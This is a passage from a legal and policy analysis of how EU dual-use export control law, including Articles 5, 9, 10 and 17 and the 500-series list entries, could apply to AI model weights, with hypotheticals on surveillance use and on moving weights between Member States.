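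If the client built only conventional missiles, however, the company would have no duty under Article 4 in either country, even if it knew exactly what the missiles were for. The missiles could not deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the military end-use rule would not apply without an embargo.

A firm that failed to get the weights from Austria might try a German supplier. When Austria imposes a licence requirement, it must normally give the other Member States relevant information about the item and the end user, which they must duly consider. Germany does not have to impose the same requirement, but BAFA could use the information to contact German suppliers.

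### Cyber-surveillance under Article 5

Article 5, new in 2021, applies to exports to any destination for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law, the law that protects people in armed conflict. For example, secret police could use a language model to read intercepted messages, a use unrelated to missiles or embargoes. A company that is informed or aware of such a use has the same duties as under Article 4, but Article 5 refers to awareness "according to its due diligence findings".

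Member States may also add a suspicion rule for surveillance, but fewer have done so than for weapons and military uses. The May 2026 note lists ten, with Belgium again only partially covered. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg have a suspicion rule only for weapons and military uses.

Unlike Article 4, Article 5 covers only cyber-surveillance items. The Regulation limits the term to dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". They work on data in telecommunications or information systems, which they may monitor, collect, extract or analyse.

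The guidelines explain "specially designed", which Annex I leaves undefined. The product must have been developed and designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it can have other uses. Surveillance is covert when the people affected cannot objectively expect it. The guidelines generally exclude products for purely commercial purposes, such as billing, marketing and network security.

The exporter must also consider how serious the likely abuse is. Systematic or widespread violations usually count as serious, and a single violation can too if its effects on the victim are severe enough. A finding by the UN, the EU or the Council of Europe is strong evidence of seriousness but is not required.

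If all Member States agree that essentially identical exports should need a licence, the Commission publishes details of the item and, where appropriate, the destinations. Member States have 30 working days to review each other's information and, in exceptional cases, can extend this period once by another 30 working days. Finding a similar product in such a publication is one of the warning signs in the guidelines.

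### Facial recognition and similar tools

The guidelines do not automatically treat facial or emotion recognition as surveillance technology, since people also use it to unlock phones and prove their identity. It could fall under Article 5 if it can monitor or analyse stored video images, but the exporter must still examine whether its developers specially designed it for covert surveillance. Cameras in a public square fall outside the definition because they film people directly and do not take data from an information system. A complete system that combines such cameras with AI could fall within it.

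When the guidelines appeared in October 2024, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI doubted that this would cover the most worrying uses. Many of these rely on footage from visible cameras, which are hard to describe as covert.

Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if somebody diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about. Commuters who see a camera above a station entrance may expect the operator to look for thefts, but may not expect software to search a month of recordings for everyone who travelled to a protest. A tool designed mainly for that search would have a fair chance of meeting the definition. A general face-matching library probably would not, because its developers did not design it mainly for that purpose, even though a programmer could use it to build the same tool.

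Tools that find security flaws raise a similar difficulty. Bromley and Maletta suggest that Article 5 could cover some "dual-intent" products, such as scanners that help organisations test their own defences but also help attackers. An AI model that searches networks for weaknesses could be one of these. A developer that built it to protect networks could usually rely on the exclusion for network security.

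Businesses had asked for the guidelines to include concrete examples and case studies, but Bromley and Maletta found none in the published version. They also reported that authorities and exporters had made only limited use of Article 5 by then, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. The guidelines do not address language models separately, so developers have to work from the definition.

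### A general model and the secret police

Suppose a foreign interior ministry wants to use the standard trillion-parameter model to read millions of intercepted messages and list the people who criticise the government. The model would analyse data from a telecommunications system without the senders' knowledge. But the company designed it for general writing and reasoning, and covert surveillance was not its main purpose, so the weights are very probably not a cyber-surveillance item.

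As a result, Article 5 would not require the company to notify its authority even if the ministry had described the plan in writing. Article 4 would not normally apply either, because finding dissidents is not one of the uses it covers. The company's Member State might be able to act under national controls for public security or human rights.

To apply Article 5, an authority could cite the guidelines' advice that exporters consider whether a product could become part of a surveillance system. Bromley and Maletta think this could extend control to some components. But a component must still meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, so the argument covers a module that sorts intercepted traffic but not a general model.

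The company can lose this protection by adapting the model. If it trained a version on intercepted messages to recognise supporters of a banned party, surveillance would be that version's main purpose. Surveillance would also be the main purpose of a package that left the weights unchanged but added software to collect messages, build a file on each sender and alert the police.

Marketing is a less certain indicator. The guidelines treat promoting a product for covert surveillance as a warning sign, but promotion does not change what engineers designed the model to do. Still, if the company had advertised the supposedly general model to intelligence services as a way to read other people's mail, and had chosen its training data with those customers in mind, an authority would have good reason to doubt the company's account of the model's main purpose.

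## National controls and national lists: Articles 9 and 10

A Member State can use Article 9 to require a licence to export a general-purpose model, whoever the customer is. Article 5 does not cover such a model, even when a foreign interior ministry wants it to find dissidents.

### How a state adopts a control under Article 9

Article 9, as published on the German legislation database Lexaris, allows national controls on two grounds, public security (including the prevention of terrorism) and human rights. The control must apply to a dual-use item that is not listed in Annex I, and the trillion-parameter model is very probably such an item. The state does not need evidence that a particular buyer plans to misuse the item, and the item does not have to be "specially designed" for any purpose.

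The state can ban the export or require a licence, and can limit the control to certain destinations. It must notify the Commission and the other Member States without delay and give its precise reasons. It must also describe the items if it has drawn up a list, and it must report any later changes. It does not need the Commission's approval. The Commission publishes the measures in the Official Journal and separately publishes a compilation of the national lists in all the EU's official languages.

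Article 9 covers only exports. If a state listed training know-how, the company would need a licence to email a training procedure to its partner abroad, but Article 8 would still govern an in-person explanation of it.

### How other states can use the entry under Article 10

Under Article 10, an exporter in another Member State needs a licence if three conditions apply:

- a Member State requires a licence for the item on the basis of a national control list adopted under Article 9;
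- the Commission has published that list;
- the exporter's own authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for a use of concern for public security or human rights.

Because of the last condition, one state's list does not automatically become law in the other 26, and exporters do not have to search every national list before each sale. But Article 10 has no equivalent of the duty to notify in Article 4. Unless another law applies, a company that knows of a worrying use can lawfully wait for the authorities to contact it, even though they may never do so.

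The uses of concern are broader than those in Article 4. If one Member State listed general-purpose weights, an authority in another could require a licence for the sale to the interior ministry, even if there were no arms embargo and the authority had not shown that the model was a surveillance product. The authority would still need some link to an intended use, and a general fear that somebody might misuse the model would probably not be enough, for the same reasons as under Article 4.

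Article 10 refers only to a state that "imposes an authorisation requirement". Read literally, this excludes an outright ban, so if a state prohibited all exports of weights, other member states could not rely on its national list entry. A court might avoid this odd result by treating a ban as a stricter form of licence requirement. A state that wanted others to follow would be safer requiring a licence and refusing most applications.

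According to the University of Liège (2023), the Commission published its first compilation of national control lists on 20 October 2023, and other member states could use Article 10 from that date. The trade newsletter WTTL reported in *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists* that the compilation contained Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing and other technologies. The July 2026 compilation contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, according to Global Sanctions.

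Germany is missing from that compilation, although the Commission had published the full German list two months earlier in its note on national measures. Both publications come under Article 9(4), and Article 10 does not specify which one counts. Under Article 10's wording, another state could probably rely on a German entry, but an exporter could argue that the entry had to be in the compilation.

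### What Member States have listed so far

The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (May 2026) lists 19 Member States with Article 9 measures. The eight without them are Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia. Nine of the 19 have controls on particular items. For the other ten, the note describes only a general power or rule.

| Member State | Main items under national control |
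|---|---|
| Finland | AI chips, computers containing them and related technology |
| France | Quantum computers, equipment for advanced electronics, certain helicopters, tear gas |
| Germany | Chipmaking and quantum items, interception centres, satellite equipment, and trucks and other goods for certain countries |
| Italy | Piston engines usable in aircraft or drones, for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan |
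| Latvia | Some weapons, aircraft parts and software for intelligence services |
| Lithuania | Many kinds of machinery and electronics, which may not leave by road for non-EU countries |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment, and chemicals and goods usable for repression for certain countries |
| Spain | Quantum computers, fast memory chips, interception systems, technology for 3D-printed guns, some fertilisers |
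| Sweden | Items in an annex to a national ordinance, which the note does not reproduce |

None of the entries in the note covers AI models, trained weights or training methods. Spain's newer list and Finland's list have no such entry either, and Global Sanctions mentions none in the July compilation. The note gives only the subjects of the French orders, and AI is not among them. AEB dates the latest Annex I update to November 2026, after both publications, so some of the national entries may now duplicate the common list.

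The German list shows how these controls usually treat software and technology. Entry 4D1901b3 covers software specially designed or modified for developing or producing certain quantum computer parts, and 4E1901b3 covers the corresponding technology. A neural network trained to design qubit circuits could fall under the software entry if a company exported it with its code, but a general-purpose model would not, even if it could suggest a design. Entries 3E1905, on technology for making gate-all-around chips, and 3D1907, on software for reconstructing chip layouts, closely match 3E505 and 3D507 in Annex I, so they affect AI models in the same way.

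Other German entries concern the centres where authorities monitor intercepted communications. Entry 5D902 covers software designed or modified specifically to perform these centres' functions, when exported to destinations outside the EU and its close partners. The company's standard model would not be covered, but a version trained to sort intercepted messages in such a centre could be.

Latvia's national list has an unusual entry with no link to listed hardware. It covers software for intelligence services, provided that its developers specially designed it to take, alter or delete computer data in secret. A hacking model built for an intelligence service could fall under it.

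Lithuania's ban, by contrast, applies to goods by their customs codes. Because the list includes computers, a company could not send a server by road from Lithuania to a non-EU country, but the ban would not stop it from sending model weights over a network.

### Finland's AI chips and Spain's new list

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024) comes closest to frontier AI. Entry 3A901.c covers chips that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting certain memory, and reach a "total processing performance" of 6,000. This score is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. In the Act's example, a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. The score counts the low-precision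 arithmetic that language models use, which the older score for listed computers in Annex I does not.

Entry 4A902 covers computers containing these chips, and 4E902 covers technology for developing, producing or using them. Despite the word "use", 4E902 probably doesn't cover the company's weights or its engineers' advice on training a model on such computers. The entry follows the General Technology Note, so the information must be "required". The score depends on the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which neither the weights nor better training methods can change.

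Spain replaced part of its national list after the May note appeared. The Ministerio de Economía, Comercio y Empresa's *Orden ECM/536/2026, de 29 de mayo* (2026), in force since 5 June, covers technology for developing or producing the electronics in Annex I entry 3A501, including advanced chips. It also lists high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use to read weights quickly. An engineer might need a licence to send unpublished design details of this memory abroad, but would not need one to explain how to train a model that runs on it.

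Some national rules could apply to the company's weights without a new list entry. The Finnish ministry requires a licence for an unlisted item if somebody intends, or may intend, to use it in a way that seriously threatens public security or the country's national security. German law allows the authorities to restrict an individual transaction to avert a danger to public security, foreign relations or other interests. In Luxembourg, an exporter who knows or suspects that an export is likely to affect national security or human rights must inform the responsible ministers. A Luxembourg developer whose tests showed that its model could help with serious attacks might already have to report a sale. But these rules are not entries on a control list, so other states could not use them under Article 10.

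### Would "public security" support an entry for weights?

The Regulation's articles do not define public security, but some of their wording suggests a narrow meaning. Article 14 refers to a state's "essential security interests" and Article 15 to "national foreign and security policy", so the drafters had other terms for defence or diplomacy. Finland's Act also names public security and national security separately. On the narrow reading, Article 9 would mainly protect people inside the state from crime, terrorism and similar dangers.

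In older cases on export controls, the EU's Court of Justice read "public security" as covering a state's external security as well as its internal security. National practice also fits this reading, since the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and the Finnish controls on AI chips would make little sense if Article 9 covered only domestic threats.

A state's case for listing weights would be strongest if they could give terrorists substantial help, for example with biological weapons or attacks on power grids. Spain's entry on 3D-printed weapons is comparable. It controls the technology for making guns, including improvised ones, whatever their accuracy or durability. Like weights, a gun design is information that anyone can copy, and the state may be more worried about unknown users than about a foreign army. Spain also lists ordinary potassium fertilisers, so an item can have many harmless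 uses and still be on a national list.

The case for listing weights is weaker if a state mainly wants to protect its own companies from foreign competitors. This is an economic aim, even if a minister calls it economic security. The training know-how falls somewhere between these cases. A state could argue that a hostile government would use it to build military models, but that argument depends on what the hostile government does over several years, whereas a finished model can be misused immediately.

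An exporter could also challenge the control as disproportionate, perhaps after the authority refused a licence. A court would probably accept a licence requirement more readily than a ban, especially if the state exempted close partners, as Germany does in many of its entries. The court might ask what the control achieved if foreign customers could download a comparable open-weight model. The state would have a good answer if it had tested the models and found a dangerous ability that open models lacked, but not if it had listed every model above a certain size without saying why size mattered.

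A member state could cite human rights to justify a different entry, for models that governments might use to find and punish their critics. The German and Spanish interception entries are precedents, though they cover specialised systems. An entry for all general-purpose weights would be harder to defend on human rights grounds, since most buyers are not involved in repression.

### A developer moves its weights from Madrid to Lisbon

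Suppose Spain adds the weights of closed frontier models to its national control list and requires a licence to export them anywhere outside the EU. Portugal has no national list. A company in Madrid has a subsidiary in Lisbon, and a customer in Brazil wants a copy of its model's weights. The table assumes that no other licence requirement applies.

| What happens | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
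| The Madrid company sends the file from Spain to Brazil | Yes, under Spain's entry |
| The Madrid company copies the file to Lisbon, already intending it for Brazil | No, under Spain's present rules on transfers |
| The Madrid company sends the file to Brazil from a server in Lisbon | Depends on how Spain words its law |
| The Lisbon subsidiary sends it after the Portuguese authority has informed it of a use of concern | Yes, under Article 10, once the Commission has published Spain's entry |
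| The Lisbon subsidiary sends it without hearing from the authority | No, even if the subsidiary knows of such a use |

Spain could have required a licence for the copy to Lisbon under Article 11(2), because the company knew that the file would leave the EU. But the May note lists no such rule in Spain, or in France or Italy, which also have national controls. Fourteen Member States have adopted transfer rules, although Belgium's are only partial and some of the others apply only in individual cases. If the company were in Finland, the ministry would require a licence for the transfer once the conditions of Article 11(2) were met, but it might not learn of the transfer in time.

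When the Madrid company sends the file from a Lisbon server, it is still the exporter, because its staff decide to transmit it. Article 12 makes the authority where the exporter is established responsible for the licence, which would be Spain's. But Spain's measure must also cover the export. If it applied to exports from Spain, as Finland's Act applies to exports "from Finland", the company could argue that the file had left from Portugal. Spain could reply that an electronic export starts where people decide on it, not where the server is. BAFA takes a similar view of remote access, but the Regulation does not settle the point.

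Using the subsidiary works better for the company, provided the subsidiary itself makes the decision. If managers in Madrid negotiate the sale and order the transfer, Spain can argue that the Madrid company remains the exporter. Spain would find it much harder to apply its controls to a subsidiary with its own management and customers.

Article 10 then works only if the Portuguese authority learns of the sale, connects it with a use of concern and informs the subsidiary before it exports the file. If the customer is a Brazilian bank that wants to automate its paperwork, the authority probably cannot require a licence under Article 10, although the same sale from Madrid would need one. The legislators may have intended this difference, since Portugal never agreed to the entry on Spain's national list. But the control fails if Spain meant it to keep the file inside the EU regardless of who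 the customer was.

Spain can warn Portugal about a sale. Under Article 14, it can also ask Portugal not to grant a licence if the export might harm Spain's essential security interests. The consultations last at most ten working days and do not bind Portugal. They are also of little use if the subsidiary doesn't need a licence, because Portugal then has no application to refuse. The warning may still help if it gives the Portuguese authority enough information to use Article 10.

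If Portugal requires a licence, Spain might gain a veto. When a company applies for an individual licence to export items located in another Member State, and the destination is not a close partner, the licensing authority must consult that state, whose objection is binding. The company has probably kept a copy of the weights in Madrid. If that copy counts as the item, Portugal has to consult Spain. Portugal could answer that the copy to be exported is in Lisbon. This is probably the better reading, since otherwise any other Member State where a copy is kept could veto the export.

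### Speed against fragmentation

In its January 2024 White Paper, the Commission warned of a patchwork of controls and unequal conditions for companies, according to the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. One result was Recommendation (EU) 2025/683 of April 2025, which the European Commission's *EU bolsters economic security with Recommendation on export controls* (2025) describes as a way for Member States to share draft lists and receive comments before adopting them.

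Under the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025), Spain would consult the Commission and the other member states before listing weights. It would tell them about the risk it had identified, the planned scope and the effect on European companies, then send them a draft. It should consider their comments but could adopt the list anyway. States that saw similar risks would coordinate and try to adopt their lists at the same time. Afterwards, they would exchange information on how the controls worked, including any measures under Article 10. Eight of the annex's 15 paragraphs include the phrase "on a voluntary basis".

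Simultaneous adoption would solve the Lisbon problem better than Article 10 does. If Portugal listed the weights on the same day as Spain, the subsidiary would need a licence even without a letter from the Portuguese authority. But the company could still set up in a third Member State, so the plan requires every Member State where a developer could realistically set up to take part. Consultation also creates a risk that a draft will leak and a developer will send its weights abroad before the control begins, a greater risk for files than for machines. The annex provides for confidentiality and secure communications, but each additional participant makes a leak more likely. The annex also advises basing entries on objective technical parameters, which is harder to do for a model than for a chip.

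The main argument for national lists is speed. Finland's controls on AI chips took effect in September 2024, about two years before the Annex I update added new advanced computing items in November 2026. Spain's interministerial board approved the latest Spanish changes on 23 March 2026, and they were in force 74 days later. A frontier model can lose much of its advantage in two years, so a control that arrives that late may protect little.

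To adopt its order quickly, however, Spain shortened the public hearing to seven working days and skipped an earlier consultation stage, and the resulting order contains apparent mistakes. Entry 3E925 covers technology for "software" specified in 3A902, but 3A902 lists memory chips. According to the order's preamble, Spain is keeping only controls that EU law has not yet taken over, yet the list includes quantum computers that Annex I already covers in entry 4A506. Article 9 does not apply to items in Annex I, so it is unclear what the Spanish entry adds.

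Even where states agree on what to control, their lists can be hard to use together. Software for reconstructing chip layouts is listed as 3D1907 in Germany, 3D901 in Spain and Finland, and 3D507 in Annex I. A company with offices in several Member States has to work out whether these entries differ and which destinations each one covers. For an AI developer that trains in one country, stores weights in another and sells from a third, that work could take more effort than the licence application.

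A state acting alone may also face more foreign pressure. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* gives the example of the Netherlands, which restricted exports by the chip equipment maker ASML under pressure from the United States. A shared EU control would make it harder for a foreign government to single out one Member State, and harder for a developer to threaten to move to another.

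These objections matter less if nearly all the weights to be controlled are in one or two Member States. National lists in those states could cover most of what an EU entry would, and take effect sooner. But a developer can copy its weights to another Member State in half an hour and have a subsidiary there sell them, whereas a chipmaking factory takes years to move. National lists would therefore work best for weights as a temporary measure, combined with a licence requirement for transfers inside the EU and, before the list takes effect, an agreement with the Member States where developers would most likely move their weights.

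## Why Annex I has no entry for AI models and who could add one

A lasting control on model weights in every Member State would require an entry in Annex I. The Commission writes that list but has little freedom to choose what goes on it.

### How an entry reaches the list

A new entry normally starts as a proposal by one government in one of the four export control regimes. The regime that covers computing is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States and Russia but not China. Technical experts from the member governments negotiate the wording, including which property of a chip to measure and where to set the threshold. The members then decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the entry. They keep these talks confidential.

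The Commission then writes the decision into Annex I by delegated act. Under Article 18, as Lexaris reproduces it, the Commission first consults experts from every Member State. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, and the act takes effect only if neither objects within two months. Either can extend this period by two months, or both can end it early by saying they will not object. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

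Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it. The annual update replaces the whole of Annex I, so if Parliament opposed an entry for weights, it would have to reject the year's other changes too, unless the Commission had put that entry in a separate act.

Regime decisions take about a year to take effect in the EU. Those from 2023 did so on 8 November 2024, those from 2024 on 15 November 2025, and those from 2025 on 20 November 2026. There is no faster procedure for adding items. Under Article 19's urgent procedure, an act applies immediately, but the Commission can use it only to remove destinations from the EU's general export authorisations. When the Commission removed Russia in May 2022, it published the act one day after adopting it.

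Exporters also get notice before an update takes effect. The Commission announced the 2026 update on 14 September, and it took effect 67 days later. If it had covered weights, a developer would have had time to copy them abroad without a licence.

### What the Commission cannot do alone

Article 17(1) requires any change to the items in Annex I to be "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that the Member States, or in some cases the Union, have accepted as members of the export control regimes or by ratifying a treaty.

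The Commission can therefore list weights only if the Member States or the Union have already accepted a commitment to control them. It cannot list them merely because its officials consider them dangerous, or because an expert group or a Member State asks it to. For computing, the commitment has to come from the Member States. The Union itself belongs only to the Australia Group and is an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the European Commission's *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026).

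Under Article 17(2), the Commission has more freedom over the destinations that general authorisations cover than over the list of items. For destinations, it only has to take regime commitments "into consideration", along with "relevant geopolitical developments". The legislators evidently knew how to grant this discretion but did not extend it to the list.

The power was also limited to five years from 9 September 2021, but it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The Commission had to report on its use of the power by December 2025, nine months before the end, but published its report on 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for opposing the renewal. In it, the Commission counts seven delegated acts, six of them updates to the list, and asks for a further five years.

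The report's delay probably does not affect the power, because Article 18 extends the power automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can still revoke it at any time, but this would not undo acts already in force.

### The deadlock in Wassenaar and the 500-series

Wassenaar has struggled to agree on new controls since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, a commentary from the law firm Akin, writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list. In the memorandum attached to the 2025 update, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission describes the regimes' changes in 2024 as "restricted in number" because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. The Commission's milder account fits later events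 better, since the 2026 update included decisions that Wassenaar took in 2025, as The Brussels Times reported.

The Commission responded to the deadlock in a White Paper on 24 January 2024. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) summarises its main proposals:

- adding items to Annex I that the regimes had not controlled because of delays in their decisions;
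- a forum where senior officials could coordinate export control policy;
- better coordination of new national lists;
- an early evaluation of the Regulation.

A public consultation on the White Paper drew only 23 replies. According to Helder, the White Paper named a delegated act under Article 17(1) as a possible way to add items to Annex I that some regime members had blocked but others supported.

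Sixteen months later, the Member States reported the commitments that route needed. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments" to control additional items, according to the preamble to the 2025 update. The Commission sent the relevant documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted the Member States' representatives on 12 June. It adopted the act on 8 September and published it on 14 November. The new 500-series entries, which include chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, took effect the next day, 176 days after the Member States had reported their commitments.

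They did the same again in 2026, and a response to one deadlock is becoming a yearly procedure. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a register of EU documents, shows that the Council's working party on dual-use goods had a draft for its meeting on 27 January and a revised version for 21 April. According to AEB, the resulting update expanded the 500-series entries for chips and chipmaking equipment.

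Holland High Tech overstates the 2025 change when it describes it as the Commission "centralising competences". Each of the 27 governments could have withheld its commitment, and national authorities still decide on licences.

### Why models are still missing

Russia's veto does not explain the absence of AI models very well, although it does explain why the list as a whole has grown slowly. Since May 2025, EU governments have had a way to list items that Russia blocks, and they have used it twice without adding models. The Australia Group, of which Russia is not a member, could in principle control models that specialise in designing toxins or viruses, but it has not done so. Russia also has no say over national lists, none of which covers weights.

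Too little support among governments explains the missing entry for AI models better than a Russian veto does. Wassenaar's talks are confidential, so a government may have proposed an entry without the public knowing. But if Russia alone had blocked the proposal, it would have been an obvious candidate for the 500-series.

Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that several governments already had national controls on emerging technologies. This helped the items that entered the 500-series, because those governments had already drafted entries, applied them and accepted the burden on their own exporters. The EU entries then extended similar controls to exporters in other Member States. No Member State has tested an entry for weights in this way.

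Governments have had opportunities to consider an Annex I entry for AI models. In October 2023 the Commission named AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnologies as the four areas of technology whose risks it wanted to assess first with the Member States. The Commission and the Member States also set up an Emerging Technology Expert Group to exchange information on such assessments, according to an earlier Commission report available on EU Monitor, a database of EU documents.

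By November 2025, each of the other three areas had gained new entries in Annex I, for chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and peptide synthesisers. The assessments may not have produced these entries, since the regimes and several governments were already working on some of the same items. The entries closest to AI were for computing hardware, and no public proposal to list models has followed the assessment of AI. The Commission's report on 2024 mentions "work on emerging technologies" only in general terms.

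Annex I probably lacks an entry for AI models partly because they are hard to define. A government can list quantum computers by their qubit counts and error rates, but it is less obvious what to measure in a model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wassenaar defined software that delivers intrusion tools by its purpose, in entry 4D004, and the United States wrote an entry for model weights, 4E091. A European government that wanted an entry could have started from the American text, even if it disagreed with the thresholds.

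The evidence that governments left AI models off the control list to spare European developers is only indirect. The Commission's 2025 memorandum gives the Union's competitiveness as one reason for keeping the list up to date. The Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* names reducing the administrative burden on businesses as one of the Regulation's aims. Both statements are general and don't explain any decision about AI models.

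The EU's chip controls are compatible with this explanation, even though the EU listed chipmaking equipment and ASML's sales are far larger than those of any European AI developer. The Netherlands had already restricted ASML's exports, so an EU entry added little to the company's burden. An entry for weights would place a new burden on companies that are trying to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. A government with such a company to protect would have a good reason to resist, and it could do so in confidential talks without explaining itself in public.

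The evidence suggests that Annex I has no entry for AI models because EU governments have not agreed on one. The difficulty of defining what to control and the cost to developers are both plausible reasons, but the public record does not show which matters more.

### Could the same route carry an entry for weights?

Nothing in the procedure rules out an entry for model weights. The 500-series already includes software for reconstructing chip layouts and technology for making gate-all-around chips, so an entry need not describe a physical object. The Member States would agree on a text and tell the Commission that they had accepted a commitment to control the item. The Commission would then add the entry in the next annual update or a separate act.

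The main political obstacle is that all 27 governments would have to agree. Article 17(1) refers to commitments accepted by "Member States", not "all Member States", so the Commission could try to act on commitments that a large majority had accepted. But the 2025 update relied on acceptance by every Member State, and a government that had refused could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the entry. In practice, France could probably block an entry that it thought would harm the French language-model developer Mistral AI, and a country with no such developer could probably block one too.

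The 500-series is also open to legal doubt because Article 17(1) may not cover commitments that the regime has not adopted. In its 2025 memorandum, the Commission interprets the article as covering "certain commitments" that Member States have made as members of Wassenaar but that are not yet on Wassenaar's list.

The wording gives this reading some support, because it refers to what the Member States have accepted rather than what a regime has decided. Wassenaar members also apply the controls through their own laws and may control items beyond the shared list. A group of members could therefore promise each other to control an extra item, and arguably accept that promise "as members".

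On the opposing reading, a commitment accepted "as members" has to result from membership. If 27 governments can create such a commitment by informing the Commission, the reference to the regimes restricts very little. According to its introduction, Annex I also implements "internationally agreed dual-use controls", which suggests agreement beyond the EU.

The Regulation's history also supports the narrower reading. In 2016 the Commission proposed a separate EU list of surveillance technology, which it could have expanded by delegated act without waiting for an export control regime to act. The final Regulation left out the list and relied on the end-use control in Article 5 instead. An exporter could argue that the legislators considered and rejected an independent EU list.

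Cyprus adds a smaller difficulty, because it is an EU Member State but not a member of Wassenaar. It can promise to control an item, but not as a member of that regime. This may be why the preamble to the 2025 update includes the words "also as members", which allow for a commitment made on some other basis. Article 17(1) does not obviously allow for one.

The Commission's reading is defensible for items that won broad support in Wassenaar's technical talks but were vetoed, because members had already negotiated those controls and only the formal decision was missing. The argument would be much weaker for weights if no government had ever proposed them in Wassenaar, because the commitment would then be an EU policy and not the result of negotiations there.

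A Member State that wanted a secure entry should therefore propose it in Wassenaar first, even if it expected Russia to refuse. The proposal would strengthen the link that Article 17(1) requires and show whether countries such as the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the control. It could also delay the entry by a year, and it would reveal to Russia which models most worried European governments.

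Governments that have accepted the commitment are unlikely to challenge the entry. A developer is more likely to do so, after the authority refuses it a licence. The developer could contest the refusal in a national court by arguing that the entry is invalid, and that court could ask the Court of Justice whether it is.

If the Court agreed with the developer, the ruling could also affect other 500-series entries, because they rest on the same reading. Member States could return to national lists, but some have already removed entries that the EU had taken over, as Spain did in 2026. The Court can keep an invalid act in force for a time to avoid a gap in controls, but it does not have to.

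### Who could act, and how fast

| Who acts | What they need | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar members, followed by the Commission | Consensus of all 42 members, then no objection from Parliament or the Council | About a year after the Wassenaar decision, plus the talks before it |
| Member States jointly with the Commission | Acceptance by all 27 in practice, then no objection from Parliament or the Council | About six months from the commitments in 2025; about ten months from the first draft in 2026 |
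| One Member State | Its own national procedure | 74 days from approval to entry into force for Spain's latest list |
| Parliament and the Council, by amending the Regulation | A Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | Over four and a half years for the present Regulation |

A single Member State can act fastest. According to Global Sanctions, a national entry applies to exports to all destinations outside the EU unless otherwise specified. But it binds exporters in other Member States only through Article 10, which leaves gaps.

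The joint route is fairly quick, but any government can veto an entry. Legislation is slow, but the Council can normally adopt it with the votes of 55% of the Member States, provided they represent 65% of the EU's population. If France alone opposed an entry for weights, it could therefore block a new 500-series commitment but not an amendment to the Regulation.

Parliament and the Council can amend Article 17(1), so its limit would not stop them from adding weights to Annex I themselves, whatever the regimes had agreed. Alternatively, they could rewrite Article 17 to let the Commission add emerging technologies on stated conditions, such as a finding of serious risk and the support of a certain number of Member States. The second option would be more useful for AI, because the Commission could revise the thresholds each year, whereas an entry written into legislation could be out of date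 before it was adopted.

The Commission proposed the current Regulation in September 2016, and the legislators adopted it in May 2021. A short amendment about one type of item might pass much faster, since the 2021 text rewrote the whole system. But it could take longer than planned if governments used it to reopen other disputes, such as how much control they should keep over their national lists.

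### Where a proposal could start

The Dual-Use Coordination Group is an obvious place to prepare an entry. It has one representative from each Member State and a chair from the Commission, and it can examine any question that the chair or a representative raises about applying the Regulation. The group met eight times in 2024 and used one of those meetings to give technical support for the annual update.

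Article 24 also lets the Coordination Group set up expert groups for specific problems, including updates to Annex I. These groups consult exporters and other affected parties where appropriate. Consultation would be especially useful for weights, because developers know which measurements they can make before a model is finished and which ones they could easily manipulate. The Emerging Technology Expert Group could do the work, or the Coordination Group could create a separate group for AI models. Neither could adopt the resulting draft, which would still need to go through one of the routes in the table.

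Models for surveillance could also start in the Coordination Group's Surveillance Technology Expert Group, where the Commission and the Member States decide case by case whether unlisted products are cyber-surveillance items. Once the Commission has published an item under Article 5, Article 5(10) requires the Member States to consider supporting its inclusion in the regimes (Respectus, *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*, 2024). This route is open to a model built to find dissidents in intercepted messages, but not to a general-purpose model.

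Any change to the Regulation itself is more likely to come from its evaluation. The Commission launched the evaluation in June 2026 to identify shortcomings in the current system and learn how it could "respond to the challenges the EU faces", according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). A public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October, with separate surveys for businesses and for researchers. AI developers and safety researchers could use it to argue for or against an entry, or to ask for clearer definitions of "software" and "technology".

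The evaluation could examine whether the 500-series needs a firmer legal basis, whether a yearly update is fast enough for AI, and whether the Commission should have an urgent procedure for adding items as well as for removing destinations. An urgent procedure would be particularly useful for weights, because it would end the two months' notice during which a developer can legally move its files.

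However, the evaluation does not oblige anyone to change the law. The Commission has until 10 September 2028 to report its main findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. If it proposed a reform only then, and the legislators took as long as they did last time, they would adopt the new rules in the spring of 2033.

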